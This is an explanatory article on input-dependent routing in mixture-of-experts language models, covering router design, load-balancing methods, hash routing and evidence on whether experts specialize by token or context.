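# Input-dependent routing and dynamic modularity in neural networks

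## Networks that choose which of their parts to run

In a neural network with input-dependent routing, each piece of input passes through only some of the network's parts, and the input determines which ones. Most of the large language models that developers now publish for download work this way. One word goes through a few per cent of the model, and the next may go through a partly different few per cent. Dynamic modularity is the broader term for a division of labour within a network that changes with the input. Engineers adopted routing because it saves computation. For people who want to know what a network has learned, it also raises the question of whether the parts that work together on one word form anything that lasts beyond that word.

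### Tokens, layers and experts

A neural network performs a series of arithmetic operations on its input. The numbers it multiplies by, called weights or parameters, start random, and training gradually adjusts them to improve the outputs. A language model takes in text as a string of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next.

Each token has a hidden state, a list of numbers that changes as it passes through the model's layers. Kimi K3, a 2026 model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 93 layers and a hidden state of 7,168 numbers, according to its model card. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a transformer layer has two sublayers. The attention sublayer moves information between tokens. It computes how relevant each earlier token is to the current one and mixes in information from the relevant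 ones, so the hidden state for "bank" can differ between a text about rivers and a text about loans. The feed-forward sublayer then works on each token separately. It multiplies the hidden state by a set of weights to get a list of intermediate values, called the sublayer's neurons, and passes these through a function that pushes many of them close to zero. It then multiplies the result by a second set of weights to return it to the original length.

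Neither sublayer overwrites the hidden state. Each adds an update to it, as Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, set out:

new hidden state = old hidden state + attention update + feed-forward update

Because the updates are summed, information from an early layer remains available to later ones unless something cancels it, and researchers can split the final hidden state into the contributions of individual parts.

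In a dense network, every token passes through all the feed-forward weights. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model keeps the attention sublayer but, in most of its layers, replaces the single feed-forward sublayer with many parallel ones, called experts. A small learned function, the router, computes a score for each expert from the token's hidden state. The layer runs only the few experts with the highest scores, called the active set for that token at that layer, and adds up their outputs, weighted by score. The other experts require no computation. Despite their name, experts are not assigned subjects, and any specialization emerges during training.

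In conditional computation, the input determines which parts of a network run, or how many. Expert layers are the most common form, but a network that skips whole layers on easy tokens also qualifies.

### From competing experts to sparse layers

When one network is trained on several different subtasks, adjustments that help with one subtask interfere with another. *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, 1991) addressed this known problem by training several small networks, called experts, together with a gating network that decides how much each expert counts on each case. The gating network is the predecessor of today's router.

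The difficulty lay in getting the experts to divide the work. Earlier systems blended the experts' outputs and compared the blend with the right answer. If d is the desired output, oᵢ the output of expert i and pᵢ the share that the gating network gives it, the error was

‖d − Σ pᵢoᵢ‖²

Under this measure each expert learns to correct whatever error the others leave behind, and many experts end up taking part in every case. Jacobs and colleagues moved the sum outside:

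Σ pᵢ‖d − oᵢ‖²

Now each expert has to produce the whole answer by itself. An expert that errs less than the weighted average on a case gains a larger share of it, and one that errs more loses share, so the experts compete. (For their experiments they used a logarithmic variant, which adapts the best-fitting expert faster early in training.)

They tried the method on recordings of four vowels from 75 speakers, using experts that could each draw only a straight line between two classes. The mixtures classified 90% of the test cases correctly, the same as ordinary networks of similar size, but needed about half as many passes through the training data. In the run that the paper traces in detail, one expert came to separate one pair of similar vowels, and two others shared the second pair. In every run, whether with four experts or eight, all but two or three experts ended with a share of practically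 zero. The lasting structure is easy to identify in a system this small, because the same expert handles the same vowels each time and its line can be drawn on a chart.

The 1991 mixture of experts was a whole model, but *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) made the mixture one component of a deeper network. It had up to thousands of experts and sat between two LSTM layers, which were common in language models before transformers. The gating network chose experts separately for each position in the text. Others had already proposed conditional computation, but it suited the hardware poorly. Graphics processors are much faster at arithmetic than at branching, and dividing a batch among many experts leaves each with too few inputs to process efficiently. Much of the 2017 paper describes engineering to get around such problems.

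Adding experts increased a model's capacity with little extra computation. In one series of models, Shazeer and colleagues raised the total number of experts from 4 to 4,096 while keeping four active and holding computation at about 8 million multiply-and-add operations per word. The model with four experts did about as well as ordinary networks that used the same amount of computation. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 24% lower with 4,096 experts. The largest expert layer in the paper had 137 billion parameters.

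Most developers of open-weight models, meaning models whose trained weights anyone can download, have since accepted that trade-off. According to ByteByteGo's *How Open-Weight Models Changed the AI Landscape*, every major open-weight language model released at the frontier in 2025 and 2026 is a mixture-of-experts transformer. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a reference collection of model designs, largely supports this. Of its 29 entries dated September to November 2026, 24 have expert layers, and the five dense ones are comparatively small, with at most 33 billion parameters.

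The leading open-weight models use only a small share of their parameters on each token. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored highest among open-weight models overall, and Amazon's Ergo scored highest among those from the United States, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Ergo uses 55 billion of its 1.1 trillion parameters on each token, according to *Amazon Unveils Ergo, Its First Open-Weights AI Model for Coding Agents* (Faisal, 2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Kimi made by training Kimi K3 further, uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion, or 3.7%. Across the 75 sparse models in Raschka's *Percent Active Parameters per Token*, the share ranges from 2.9% to 20.8%.

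Routing changes only part of such a model's computation from token to token. Kimi K3.1 Pro selects 16 of 896 experts in each expert layer. Even if all 2.8 trillion of its parameters were in the 896 experts of these layers, the selected ones would hold only about 50 billion. The model has 104 billion active parameters, so at least half of them must belong to parts that run on every token, including the attention sublayers and two "shared" experts per layer that the router cannot switch off.

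### World models, goals and planners

Some researchers hope to find functional units in trained networks that are larger than one that separates two vowels. Three kinds come up often. None has an agreed definition, but workable definitions are possible.

A world model is a set of states inside a network that track the current condition of some part of the world and how it would change, and that influence the network's outputs. For example, a network trained to continue written records of chess games has a world model of the board if its hidden states encode the positions of the pieces, and if altering those states changes its next move to suit the altered board.

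A goal is an internal state that picks out an outcome and steers the network's outputs toward it in varied circumstances. If someone could change that state without changing the network's knowledge, the outputs would be steered toward a different outcome. In the chess case, the network might start using its knowledge of the game to lose.

A planner is a process that works out possible later steps and uses them to choose the current one. A chess network that has only memorized good replies to familiar positions has no planner, although its play may look the same for a while.

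All three definitions require the network to use the thing in question. If a researcher can extract the positions of the pieces from a hidden state but nothing downstream depends on them, the network does not have a world model in this sense.

Someone assessing whether a system is safe to use has good reason to want its goals, knowledge and planning in separate parts. Behavioural tests cover a limited range of situations, and two systems with different goals can act alike in all of them. If the goal had a definite location, the assessor could examine it directly and check whether it was also active in untested situations. Separate parts would also make repair easier, because engineers could change a goal without damaging the knowledge around it. If the planner could be switched off, the assessor could measure how much of the system's competence came from planning. But a trained network won't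 necessarily have these separate parts. It may have no planner at all, or its planning may be too mixed up with everything else to isolate.

Even in a dense network, the search is hard because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons. Each concept gets a direction in the space of neuron activity, nearly at right angles to the others, instead of its own neuron. This works because most concepts are absent from any given stretch of text and so rarely interfere with one another.

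One tool for untangling them is the sparse autoencoder. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) describes it as a second network that learns to turn a list of activity values into a longer list, almost all zeros, from which it can approximately rebuild the original. Each entry in the longer list is a feature, and in the ideal case it stands for a single concept. Another tool is ablation, switching off a part and observing what changes in the output. A change is direct evidence that the output depends on that part, but switching off a part that matters may have little effect if other parts compensate.

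### What could persist

Expert layers add a difficulty of their own, because the parts at work differ from token to token. Two models that Raschka's gallery added in November 2026 select 8 of 128 experts in each expert layer. The number of different sets of eight is

128! / (8! × 120!) ≈ 1.43 trillion

and that is for one layer. Two such sets drawn at random would have no expert in common about 59% of the time. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 16 of 896, the number of possible sets is about 7 × 10³³. If a planner is whatever group of parts does the planning, and the group can differ at every token in this many ways, it is fair to doubt that there is any lasting part to find.

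These figures count the sets a router could choose, but routers do not choose at random. In practice, a router might repeatedly use only a few hundred of the trillion possible sets. Researchers have to measure how often real routers repeat their choices.

This doubt also involves conflating three things that could persist: the stored weights, the rule that selects among them, and the set active on one occasion. A volunteer fire brigade similarly has members, a rule for whom to call, and a crew that turns out on a particular night. The crew may never be the same twice, but the town still has a brigade. It would not have one if each fire were put out by whoever happened to be passing.

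An expert's stored weights stay fixed once training ends, and they remain at the same place in the same layer even when the expert is idle for a thousand tokens. But the same weights can do different jobs on different inputs, and Lasy and colleagues argue that a typical expert serves several unrelated kinds of input. An assessor who has located an expert therefore still has to find out whether it does one job.

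The selection rule persists too, because the router consists of weights like the rest of the model. The same hidden state at the same layer usually leads to the same active set. If hidden states that call for planning always led to the same few experts, or to interchangeable ones, the model would have a planner in the same sense that the town has a brigade, even if those experts were idle most of the time. Deciding what counts as "the same" planner would require separate criteria, which are harder to set when the experts are interchangeable.

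The active set lasts for one token at one layer, but its output can last longer because the layer adds it to the hidden state, and attention can carry it forward to later tokens. A plan might therefore persist for a whole paragraph after the experts that produced it have stopped running. Finding that plan in the hidden states would be useful to an assessor, but it would not establish that the model has a lasting planner. For that, the assessor would need to know whether the same parts will produce the next plan, which depends on how the router selects them.

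## How a router selects experts and how training keeps all of them in use

In most expert layers the router is a single matrix, with one row of numbers for each expert. The layer multiplies the token's hidden state x by this matrix and gets one score per expert, zᵢ. The score tends to be high when x points in much the same direction as the expert's row. The layer keeps the k highest scores and drops the rest. A function called softmax turns the kept scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

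wᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ), summing over the k kept experts

Each selected expert Eᵢ then processes x, and the layer adds up the results:

y = Σ wᵢEᵢ(x)

Shazeer and colleagues used this form in 2017, and also added some random noise to the scores before selecting.

### A layer with four experts

Suppose a layer has four experts and selects two of them for each token (k = 2). Each hidden state has two numbers, where a real model's would have thousands. Token A has the hidden state (2, 1) and token B has (−3, 1).

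| Expert | Router row | Score, token A | Weight, token A | Score, token B | Weight, token B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2.0 | 0.73 | −3.0 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 1.0 | 0.27 | 1.0 | 0.38 |
| 3 | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | (−0.5, 0) | −1.0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.62 |

Row 1 gives token A a score of 1 × 2 + 0 × 1 = 2.0. Experts 1 and 2 score highest. Since exp(2.0) ≈ 7.39 and exp(1.0) ≈ 2.72, expert 1 gets a weight of 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) ≈ 0.73 and expert 2 gets 0.27. For token B the layer runs experts 4 and 2. Expert 2 has the same score as before, but its weight rises to 0.38 because expert 4 outscores it by less than expert 1 did. An expert's weight therefore depends on the scores of the other selected experts as well as its own.

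### How the router learns

Training computes a gradient for each weight in the network, which measures how the error would change if that weight rose slightly, and then moves the weight in the direction that lowers the error. The selection of experts has no useful gradient. If expert 1's score for token A rises from 2.0 to 2.01, the layer still runs experts 1 and 2. But expert 1's share, 0.73, does change, and this affects the error because the share multiplies expert 1's output. If a larger share would have lowered the error, training moves row 1 toward x, and expert 1 then scores higher on similar tokens. After many such steps, one expert's score may overtake another's and change the selection.

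The router can learn from the model's errors only if the weights can vary. With k = 1, softmax over the single kept score always gives 1, so the router can't learn this way. Shazeer and colleagues conjectured that a layer needed at least two active experts. Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, trained layers with one active expert by applying the softmax to all the scores before selecting. In the example, expert 1 would then have a weight of 0.61 on token A, which would still change with the score. Their fastest single-expert model reached a set level of quality in 63 hours of training, compared with 69 for the fastest version with two active experts.

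If the layer selects experts before applying the softmax, an unselected expert has a weight of zero, and the token changes neither that expert nor its router row. *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva, 2026) shows that, for a selected expert, the gradients for its router row and for each row of its input weights are all multiples of the token's input vector x. The router row and the expert therefore accumulate updates from the same tokens. In three published models, higher router scores were associated with stronger responses from the selected expert's neurons.

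Ahrac and colleagues then replaced the learned router with one that has no trained weights. It keeps a running average of the hidden states each expert has received and sends each token to the experts whose averages it most resembles. In a model with about a billion parameters, this raised perplexity only modestly. A router row therefore seems to be largely a summary of its expert's past inputs, which gives some reason to treat the row and the expert as one lasting unit.

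### Why routing collapses, and the usual remedy

The same feedback can harm a model. Early in training, some experts score slightly higher by chance. They receive more tokens, improve faster and score higher still, while the others stay close to their random starting point. Shazeer and colleagues trained a model with 256 experts and no balancing. Its busiest expert received 17.8 times the average load. Each token went to four experts, so this one processed more than a quarter of all tokens. The model's perplexity was 39.8, compared with about 35.6 for the same model with balancing. A balanced model with only 32 experts reached 39.7, so the collapse raised perplexity about as much as removing seven-eighths of the experts.

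Uneven use also wastes time. Developers spread a large model's experts over many processors, and the processors that finish early have to wait for the one with the busiest expert.

The usual remedy is an auxiliary loss, a penalty for uneven use that training minimizes along with the prediction error. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026), from October, still describes it as standard. In the version that Fedus and colleagues used, it is

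auxiliary loss = N × Σ fᵢPᵢ

where N is the number of experts, fᵢ the share of tokens that go to expert i, and Pᵢ the average probability that a softmax over all the experts gives it. With four experts in even use, every fᵢ and Pᵢ is 1/4, and the loss is 4 × (4 × 1/16) = 1. If the router sends every token to one expert with full confidence, the loss is 4 × 1 × 1 = 4. In general it is 1 for even use and N for total collapse. The shares fᵢ are counts and have no gradient, but the probabilities Pᵢ do, and training pushes them down hardest for the experts that already receive the most tokens. Fedus and colleagues multiplied the penalty by 0.01 before adding it to the prediction error.

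The penalty applies whether or not the busy expert was the right one for its tokens. *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) found that a strong penalty made predictions noticeably worse, while a weak one left the load uneven.

The auxiliary loss also changes the router. Because Pᵢ covers all the experts, every token now contributes to the gradient of every router row, including the rows of experts that never processed it. Ahrac and colleagues trained two models from the same starting weights, one with the auxiliary loss and one with the bias method described below. They then measured how similar the router rows were in direction, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. In the three layers they examined, the average was 0.57 to 0.63 with the loss and 0.13 to 0.32 without it. The model with the auxiliary loss also had a penalty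 on the size of the router scores, so the auxiliary loss may not explain the whole gap.

### Balancing with a bias

Wang and colleagues proposed a method that adds no penalty. Each expert has a bias bᵢ, which the layer adds to its score only when selecting. After each training batch (the texts that the model processes between two updates of its weights), the bias moves by a small fixed step u:

bᵢ rises by u if expert i received fewer tokens than average, and falls by u if it received more

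Suppose the four biases in the example have reached −1.2, 0, 0.4 and 0. Token A's selection scores are then 0.8, 1.0, 0.9 and −1.0, so the layer runs experts 2 and 3. Their weights are still computed from the original scores, 1.0 and 0.5, and are 0.62 and 0.38.

In a model with 3 billion parameters, the busiest expert's load was 4% above average with this method and 52% above average with the auxiliary loss. Perplexity was also slightly better, at 7.92 compared with 7.97. The biases remain in the finished model, so the choice of experts for a token depends partly on how many tokens each expert received during training.

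### Designs that change what an expert can become

Balancing controls how much work an expert gets, but other design choices, such as the number and size of experts, affect what it can specialize in. In *DeepSeekMoE*, Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024) argued that when a layer has only 8 or 16 large experts, each one has to handle many kinds of tokens, and several learn the same common knowledge.

DeepSeekMoE splits each expert into smaller ones and runs proportionally more of them, which leaves the parameter count and the computation the same but allows many more combinations of experts. For example, splitting each expert into four turns a layer that selects 2 of 16 experts into one that selects 8 of 64, which raises the number of possible combinations from 120 to about 4.4 billion. DeepSeekMoE also sets some experts aside as shared experts, which run on every token regardless of the router,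 so the routed experts have less need to store what every token requires.

Their test model had 2 billion parameters, one shared expert, and 63 routed experts, seven of which ran for each token. Its loss (the logarithm of perplexity, so lower is better) was 1.808. GShard, an earlier design that runs two larger experts per token, reached 1.867 with the same number of total and active parameters. When Dai and colleagues switched off the shared expert and ran an eighth routed expert instead, the loss rose to 2.414, which is worse than the 2.060 of a dense model with a tenth of the parameters.

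The ablation shows that this particular trained model depended on its shared expert. It doesn't support the paper's broader conclusion that routed experts cannot replace a shared one. GShard does well without a shared expert, so routed experts can evidently learn the common material when nothing else supplies it. A shared expert runs on every token, which makes it the easiest persistent component to find in such a model, but also means an assessor can't infer anything about the input from the fact that it is running.

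In another design, called expert choice, each expert takes a fixed number of tokens, the ones that score highest for it, so the load is perfectly even. But whether an expert takes a given token depends on the other tokens in the batch, including later words in the same text. During training, the model can therefore pick up information about the word it is supposed to predict. For a nine-layer model with 16 experts and an average of two per token, Wang and colleagues calculated that the assignments could leak 50 bits per token, when 15 bits are enough to identify one entry in a vocabulary of 32,000. This information is missing when the model generates text, because the later words do not exist yet, so expert choice is a poor fit for models that write one token at a time.

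With expert choice, a hidden state also doesn't determine its active set on its own, because the same hidden state can go to different experts depending on the other tokens in the batch. Capacity limits have a milder version of this effect. In the models of Fedus and colleagues, each expert processes at most a fixed number of tokens per batch, and any excess tokens, typically fewer than 1% of all tokens, skip the expert layer.

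### Routing without a learned router

Roller, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2021), in *Hash Layers For Large Sparse Models*, replaced the learned router with a fixed table, drawn up before training, that assigns every token in the vocabulary to one expert. "Bank" would go to the same expert in every sentence. The expert still receives the full hidden state, which includes information about context, but the context doesn't affect which expert is chosen.

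On Reddit discussions, a dense model had a perplexity of 24.90. Replacing one of its feed-forward sublayers with 64 experts lowered it to 23.65 with the learned single-expert routing of Fedus and colleagues, and to 23.16 with a fixed table that assigns each token to an expert. A random table did nearly as well, at 23.22. Grouping similar tokens under the same expert was worse, at 23.90. Routing by a token's position in the text gave 25.07, slightly worse than having no experts. The choice of expert apparently has to carry some information about the token, though the grouping need not be meaningful.

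Learned routing beat a fixed table in some comparisons. With five expert layers of 16 experts each, Roller and colleagues measured 23.00 for the best learned version and 23.21 for the table. They suspected that learning to route matters more when there are few experts. Dai and colleagues' results, also with 16 experts per layer, are consistent with this. At equal computation, the loss was 2.060 for a dense model, 1.932 with a fixed table and 1.881 with a learned router. The fixed table therefore achieved about 70% of the learned router's improvement over the dense model.

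An expert in a hashed layer may well be specialized, in that it has adapted to its own tokens and would do badly on others. But those tokens are an arbitrary slice of the vocabulary with no common subject. A model's good performance is therefore weak evidence that its experts have divided the work in a meaningful way.

Hash routing has since been used in large models. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a family of open-weight models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters. Their first several layers assign experts by a fixed function of the token, where the predecessor had dense sublayers. The other layers use learned routers and have small routed experts alongside shared ones. The bias method balances the load across the routed experts, and a slight auxiliary loss prevents extreme imbalance within a single text.

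Developers still use different balancing methods. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, list OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b as trained with an auxiliary loss, and Trinity Mini and Moonlight as trained without one. They also prove, for a simplified case, that such a loss makes the router ignore whatever all the hidden states have in common.

### How many texts to balance over

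The formula for the auxiliary loss doesn't specify which tokens to count. In many training programs, each processor counts only the tokens in the few texts it is working on. If those texts are all code, the loss pushes the router to spread their tokens evenly across all the experts, and no expert can specialize in code without raising the loss. In *Demons in the Detail*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) had the processors exchange their counts, so that the load only had to be even over a much larger and more varied set of texts. GSM8K in the table is a test of school mathematics problems.

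| Total parameters | Sequences balanced over | Perplexity | GSM8K score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 billion | 4 → 512 | 7.35 → 7.20 | 21.3 → 25.4 |
| 15 billion | 16 → 512 | 5.78 → 5.60 | 48.1 → 54.3 |
| 43 billion | 8 → 128 | 5.86 → 5.78 | 42.1 → 46.3 |

These gains are large for a change in how the counting is done. In the smallest model, counting over eight sequences instead of two helped more than running six experts per token instead of four.

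A wider count includes both more tokens and more varied ones. To separate the two effects, Qiu and colleagues computed the balancing loss on a random sample of tokens from the whole batch, no larger than one processor's share. Perplexity was 7.21, close to the 7.20 of full global balancing and well below the 7.38 of local balancing, so the benefit comes from the greater variety of tokens.

A model that switched from local to global balancing after a tenth of its training ended at 7.28, recovering only about half of the gain. Qiu and colleagues take this as a sign that routers settle early in training.

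Global balancing also changed which experts the models used. With local balancing, no expert received more than 15% of the tokens in code or mathematics, and the models used the experts in much the same way in every domain. With global balancing, many experts received over 20% of the mathematics tokens. Several kinds of Chinese text relied on similar experts, which hardly overlapped with those used for code. These results show how often the router selects each expert. Qiu and colleagues did not test what the experts contribute, so some of the frequently selected ones may do nothing distinctive.

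Balancing the load over the whole batch slows training, because the load can still be uneven at any one moment. The largest model trained 5.8% more slowly. Adding back a very weak local penalty more than halved the slowdown and lost little of the gain.

The number of sequences used for balancing also affects how the auxiliary loss and the bias method compare. In the smallest model, the bias method was clearly worse when both balanced over four sequences (8.52 against 8.17) and nearly level when both used 512 (8.08 against 8.04). Its earlier advantage may have come more from balancing over a larger set of sequences than from the lack of a penalty.

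### A test with a known division of labour

It is hard to judge how well a router has divided ordinary text, because nobody knows the right division. In *MoE Routing Testbed*, Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026) used text with an obvious candidate, division by language. They trained small models on Wikipedia articles in German, Korean, Japanese, Chinese, Hebrew, Thai, Hindi and Arabic, which mostly use different scripts. The models had a single layer with 32 experts, four of which ran on each token, so each of the eight languages could have four experts to itself.

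For comparison, they built a reference router that enforces this division. It sends tokens that clearly belong to one language to that language's four experts, and lets the model route the rest, such as digits and punctuation, without restriction. The reference router gave a lower loss than any learned router they tried when the rule applied to about half the tokens, but it did worse than learned routing when the rule applied to all of them.

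They scored the learned routers on two measures. Routing purity is the share of an expert's tokens that come from its most frequent language, averaged over the experts:

purity = (1/E) Σ (largest single-language share of expert i's tokens)

where E is the number of experts. It is 1 if every expert serves one language, and 1/8 if every expert receives all eight equally. Utilization measures how evenly the experts share the load.

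Falke and colleagues trained 98 models, varying the balancing method, its strength and the number of sequences over which expert use was balanced. With balancing over a single sequence, purity and utilization traded off almost linearly. Balancing over more sequences, up to 64, allowed more of both. The choice of method made less difference. The auxiliary loss, the bias method and two procedures that compute a balanced assignment directly all worked well when balancing covered enough sequences. Strict capacity limits undid the benefit, because an expert that receives most of the Thai tokens in a batch of Thai text soon reaches its limit and cannot process them all.

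Models that combined high purity with high utilization also predicted text better. The rank correlation between a combined score and the loss was −0.80, where −1 would mean that a higher score always went with a lower loss. When Falke and colleagues trained the same 98 configurations on an ordinary mix of training data, the correlation between the testbed score and the loss weakened to −0.28. They attribute this to noise in small models. Clean specialization could also help less when the data do not divide neatly into eight parts.

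A larger experiment supports their reading. They trained models with 9.6 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens of the ordinary mix. At the same utilization, balancing over 64 sequences gave a lower loss than balancing over 4, with the largest gains on mathematics and scientific papers. But the ordinary mix has no reference division, so specialization is only the likely explanation for the lower loss. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) also needed broad balancing for stable training when they confined each document to its own pool of experts.

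High purity in the testbed does not show that a router responds to what a passage is about, because a router could also achieve it from individual tokens alone. Falke and colleagues computed purity only over tokens whose language a small classifier could identify without context. A fixed table like the one Roller and colleagues used could send almost all such tokens to the right experts.

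## Whether a router responds to the token or its context

At the first layer, the hidden state a router receives is still close to a fixed vector for the token, and it contains more information about the surrounding text with each layer. Whether the router responds to the token or its context therefore depends on what the hidden state contains at that layer and how much of that information the router's weights use.

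### What follows from a linear router

In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang and colleagues start from the router being a linear map, given by a single matrix P. The scores of two tokens with hidden states h₁ and h₂ therefore differ by P(h₁ − h₂), so similar hidden states must get similar scores. But dissimilar hidden states can get similar scores too. Suppose the hidden states in the four-expert layer above had a third number, and every router row multiplied it by zero. Two tokens that differed only in that number would get identical scores, however large the difference.

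Their Proposition 1 turns this into a bound. Let Π be the operation that keeps the r directions in which the hidden states of real text are largest and discards the rest. Then

‖Ph₁ − Ph₂‖ ≤ ‖PΠ‖ × ‖Π(h₁ − h₂)‖ + ‖P(I − Π)(h₁ − h₂)‖

The double bars mean length for a vector and, for a matrix, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The first term multiplies the router's sensitivity to the main directions by the distance between the two tokens along them. The second term is the contribution of the discarded directions, which is small if little of the hidden state lies along them. The bound supports only the claim that similar hidden states are sufficient to explain similar expert use, though the paper's abstract calls them "both necessary and sufficient".

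Wang and colleagues checked this on the middle layer of five pretrained models, comparing all pairs of tokens within 16 passages of web text. In every model, tokens with similar hidden states had similar scores, but so did some tokens with different hidden states. Among 100 web texts and 100 mathematics texts, those with similar average hidden states also used similar experts. A web text and a mathematics text usually had less similar hidden states than two texts of the same kind, which is a simple explanation for why different domains tend to use different experts.

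The bound is less informative about which experts run, because selection has a cut-off and a tiny change in score can swap one expert for another. When Wang and colleagues kept only the 1,200 largest of the hidden state's 2,048 directions, the top-scoring expert rarely changed, but the sixth-ranked one changed for more than 40% of tokens. Directions that make up very little of the hidden state therefore still help determine which experts run.

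### What load balancing does to shared directions

Proposition 2 concerns whatever all the hidden states have in common. Write each one as

hᵢ = μ + ξᵢ

where μ is the same for every token and ξᵢ is what distinguishes token i. A large μ upsets the balance. In the four-expert layer, adding (10, 0) to every hidden state would raise expert 1's score by 10 and lower expert 4's by 5. Tokens A and B, which used different pairs of experts before, would both go to experts 1 and 2.

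The proof uses a simplified balancing loss, the squared distance between the experts' average probabilities and an even split. When scores are small, softmax is nearly linear, and the average probability of expert e comes to about

1/E + (1/E) × (e's score from μ − the average expert's score from μ)

where E is the number of experts. The ξᵢ drop out because they average to zero. The loss can be close to its minimum only if μ gives every expert the same score. Adding the same amount to every score changes neither the ranking nor the softmax weights, so μ then has no effect on routing.

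This assumes small scores and a router trained for balance alone. Real training also minimizes prediction error, so Wang and colleagues expect the router's response to μ to weaken but not vanish. They found such weakening in gpt-oss-20b, whose developers used an auxiliary loss. Its hidden states grew more alike with depth, but after layer 11 the router's outputs did not. Trinity Mini, trained without that loss, showed no weakening. DeepSeek V2 Lite and Moonlight, which share an architecture, differed in the same way. But in both pairs, the model without the loss also used a different optimizer (the procedure that turns gradients into weight updates), so these comparisons cannot isolate the effect of the loss.

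The proposition may explain why balancing over a few texts harms specialization. In a batch of only code, whatever marks the texts as code is part of μ, and the next batch has a different μ. Hidden states also affect balance before any training. *Depth scaling and Muon enable balanced expert usage in MoE training* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick) shows that a random router spreads tokens well across experts if their hidden states are diverse, but sends them to the same experts if the hidden states have collapsed together.

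Proposition 2 also complicates the view of Ahrac and colleagues that greater similarity between router rows indicates that specialization has eroded. A component shared by all the rows adds the same amount to every score, so only the differences between rows affect selection. Those differences could remain even when the rows look very similar.

### The same word in different contexts

*OpenMoE* (2024) reported that routing depended almost entirely on the token. In its models, which had 32 experts per layer, the fragment "ed" went to the same few experts whether it ended "preferred" or "led". The router tended to send "have", "has" and "had" to one expert, and "can", "will" and "would" to another. It tended to send "=", "and" and line breaks to an expert that had seemed to specialize in mathematics and code, where those tokens are common. The paper called this context-independent specialization.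 Its plots came from the third expert layer, because the layers had not seemed to differ much.

Wang and colleagues ran the word "apple" through gpt-oss-20b in an everyday text and in a coding text. The sets of active experts overlapped heavily in the first layer and less in later ones. A six-token sentence in everyday and medical contexts gave a similar result. Wang and colleagues believe the older finding that routing depends on the token arose from insufficient training, but they did not test this, and *OpenMoE* reports evidence against it. Routing for the tokens it tracked barely changed between checkpoints, even after the developers changed the mix of training data and the training objective. DeepSeek-MoE, from another developer, had the same token preferences. Mixtral did not, perhaps because its developers started from a trained dense model. *FLAME-MoE* (2025) found that token preferences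 grew stronger during training, but it tracked only the tokens that ended up most specialized, which biases the result toward a rising trend.

Depth explains the disagreement better. In *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation*, Hayashi, Mukunoki and colleagues (2026) had a Qwen3.5 model write 851 versions of a sorting function from one prompt. The model selects 8 of 256 experts in each of its 40 layers. They measured the overlap between two sets of selected experts as the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in either, so two sets of eight with six in common score 6/10. Programs count as equivalent in the table if they compile to identical machine instructions.

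| Layer | Same token, equivalent programs | Same token, different programs | Different tokens, different programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 14 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| 26 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 34 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.16 |

The token affects routing at every depth, but most in the first layer. Two random sets of experts would have an overlap score of about 0.016. By the middle layers, different tokens share nearly three of their eight experts. The same token keeps only about six of its eight experts even between equivalent programs, which differ almost only in comments and blank lines. All 851 programs answer the same request, so the same token's expert sets would probably overlap less across unrelated texts.

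Later layers do not simply route by context, though. *OLMoE* (2024) measured what share of a token's occurrences go to a particular expert, both for the token being read and for the one that comes next, and found higher shares in later layers. These layers may partly sort hidden states by the word the model is about to produce.

Lasy and colleagues tested how well different descriptions of an expert predict where it will be active in gpt-oss-20b. Their score combines precision and recall, and always guessing "active" would score 0.26. A list of the 100 tokens that most often accompany each expert scored 0.30. Summaries of token statistics written by a language model scored 0.35 for single tokens and 0.42 for tokens together with their predecessors. Descriptions built from features of the hidden state scored 0.49. Even these leave much of the routing unexplained, but token identity alone clearly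 explains much less.

A router that responds to context may be responding to a word's meaning or just to the words around it. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, compared "bank" in "muddy river bank" and "The central bank". The model selected four experts for each use at each of three successive routing steps, and the two uses shared one expert, then one, then two (overlaps of 14.3%, 14.3% and 33.3%). They call the routing "genuinely semantic", but they tested only this pair and did not compare two different sentences about river banks. The model is also unusual, with 76 to 84 million parameters and 1,024 single-neuron experts per layer, selected by the angle between vectors in a 64-dimensional space.

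In *Semantic Specialization in MoE Appears with Scale*, Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025) compared expert overlap in 1,000 pairs of sentences that share a word, used in the same sense in some pairs and in different senses in others. DeepSeek-R1 and two Mixtral models all had less overlap when the senses differed. The gap was widest in the middle layers and larger in the bigger models. Wording differs within the pairs in both groups, so it cannot easily explain the gap on its own. DeepSeek-R1 had the largest gap, but it also has far more experts per layer than Mixtral, so its size may not be the reason.

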